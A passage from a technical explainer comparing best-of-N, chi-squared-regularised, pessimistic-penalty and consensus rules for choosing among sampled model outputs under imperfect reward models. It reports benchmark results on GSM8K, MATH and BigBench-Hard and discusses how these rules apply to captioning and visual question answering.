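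Huang and colleagues' guarantees reflect this difference. Their bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a good alternative has two parts. One shrinks as $N$ grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The other is proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's average squared error on the model's ordinary responses, so quadrupling the pool doubles it. The bound for the chi-squared rule doesn't grow with $N$.

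They tested both rules on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy, compared with no selection, for the language model Phi-3-Mini with $N = 8{,}192$.

| Scorer | Best-of-N | Chi-squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
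| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Across all three tasks, the chi-squared rule scored higher than best-of-N in eight of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparisons also favour the chi-squared rule, because it used the best $\beta$ while best-of-N used the full pool, even if a smaller one would have worked better.

Sriraman and Block (2026) later defended best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They point out that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ mostly did better than the chi-squared rule in the earlier experiments or needed fewer samples. They also prove that, if the scorer usually orders pairs of typical responses correctly, a well-chosen $N$ is enough to reach the best achievable win rate, which is the share of comparisons that the selected response wins. Best-of-N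 can still get worse when $N$ is too large, so they propose another regularised rule whose guarantee does not weaken as $N$ grows.

### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar candidates

A pessimistic rule lowers a candidate's score where the scorer is likely to be unreliable:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i}\left[s(y_i) - \lambda\,\alpha(y_i)\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how unfamiliar a response is. Yu and colleagues calculate it with a second, smaller network trained to predict the reward model's internal features for the language model's ordinary responses. The penalty is the squared error of this prediction, which should be small for familiar responses and large for unfamiliar ones. Training the second network requires questions and sampled responses but no ratings. The rule relies on the reward model making its worst errors on unfamiliar responses.

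In the five-caption example, the rule returns C, the best caption, when $\lambda$ is between about 0.09 and 0.2. It returns A when $\lambda$ is between 0.2 and 3.6, and the vague caption B when $\lambda$ is higher. It is the only one of these rules that can return C every time, but only within that narrow range.

Yu and colleagues trained the smaller network on responses to GSM8K's training questions. They tested the rule on new GSM8K questions, the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard. Llama-3.2-3B generated up to 512 responses to each question. The table shows the best accuracy at any pool size, followed by accuracy at $N = 512$.

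| Basis for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined rule's best accuracy was 3.3 points higher than best-of-N's best, so tuning the pool size for best-of-N could not have matched the gain. On the other two tasks, the penalty alone worked best, and adding the reward model only made selection worse.

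Part of the gain may come from avoiding badly formatted answers rather than from recognising sound reasoning. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 responses, even though it did not present its answer in the required form. The penalty moved that solution to 996th place. An accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard also suggests that many selected responses had formatting problems.

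The penalty worked over a fairly wide range of weights. On GSM8K at $N = 512$, accuracy was between 80.2% and 81.0% when the penalty had 60% to 80% of the weight, but 72.5% when it had 20%, hardly better than with no penalty. Networks that predicted the features more accurately did slightly worse at selection, because they also predicted the features of strange responses well. The choice of features also mattered. When the smaller network learned to predict the output of a randomly initialised network instead, the best accuracy at any pool size was no higher than that of best-of-N.

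### What has been tested on captions and visual questions

These results come from text-only language models, and there is much less evidence for captioning. The closest test is ECO, the entry in the 2024 caption-selection contest. Its weighted sum of image-text similarity and consensus is the closeness rule with $\beta \approx 0.28$.

The sum did better than image-text similarity alone on every metric. But Jeong and colleagues appear to have chosen the weight by its effect on CIDEr, and no one rated the captions, so the result does not show that the closeness rule prevents metric exploitation.

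Two related systems use similar ideas for other purposes. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) matches images with existing captions by adding a consensus term to an image-text score, and sets that term's weight using held-out labelled data. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (2023) aims to produce a caption that distinguishes one image from others that look very similar. It uses the captioner's probabilities to narrow the possible continuations of a caption, then ranks the remaining ones partly with CLIP.

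Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection with images in robot control. They found modest gains, and no single $\beta$ was best for both safety and task completion under every kind of scorer error. No one appears to have tested chi-squared or pessimistic selection directly on captions or VQA.

For short VQA answers, the closeness rule would combine a verifier's score with a majority vote. In the earlier example, the model answered "seed" five times and "leaf", the right answer, three times. If only identical answers count as similar, each "seed" matches four of the other seven answers, and each "leaf" matches two. The system would return "leaf" only if the verifier scored it at least $2\beta/7$ higher. With a large $\beta$, the system would therefore repeat the vote's mistake, while with a small one it would follow the verifier's score.

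### When the rules fail

Closeness cannot remove an error that most of the pool shares. If captions B and D in the example were copies of E, the average similarity would be 0.76 for E and 0.60 for A. The repetitive caption would then score highest on both terms and be selected at any positive $\beta$. Soft selection would return it at least 60% of the time. Pessimism might fail too, because a network trained on this captioner's output would probably learn to treat repetition as normal. Shared errors are a particular risk when a captioner is trained on the metric that later selects its captions, since such training can make a rare flaw common.

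An unfamiliarity penalty can also reject good captions. Caption C is less familiar than A because it names a breed and describes the rug, and a stronger penalty loses those details. The same could happen to a correct caption of an object that was rare in the training data. The closeness and probability terms also favour ordinary captions, so all three can make descriptions more generic. Yu and colleagues similarly criticise the chi-squared rule as too cautious because it holds back all unusual responses equally, including good ones.

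Closeness is also expensive to calculate for large pools, although faster methods such as that of Jinnai and Ariu reduce the cost.

Each rule's strength has to be set, which requires a measure of quality that does not share the scorer's errors. In the 2024 experiments on regularised best-of-N, the best $\beta$ ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the scorer and the instructions, so a value that works in one system may be useless in another. As few as ten instructions were enough to find a $\beta$ that beat best-of-N, but a reward model supplied the ratings in those experiments. For captions, people would have to rate the ones selected at each setting, because a metric related to the scorer could favour a setting that exploits both.

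Choosing a setting is also a form of selection. If a developer tries 20 values of $\beta$ on a few images and reports the highest result, that result will probably be too high, for the same reason that the top score in a pool is too high. A fair test uses new images and compares the tuned rule with best-of-N with an equally well-tuned pool size.
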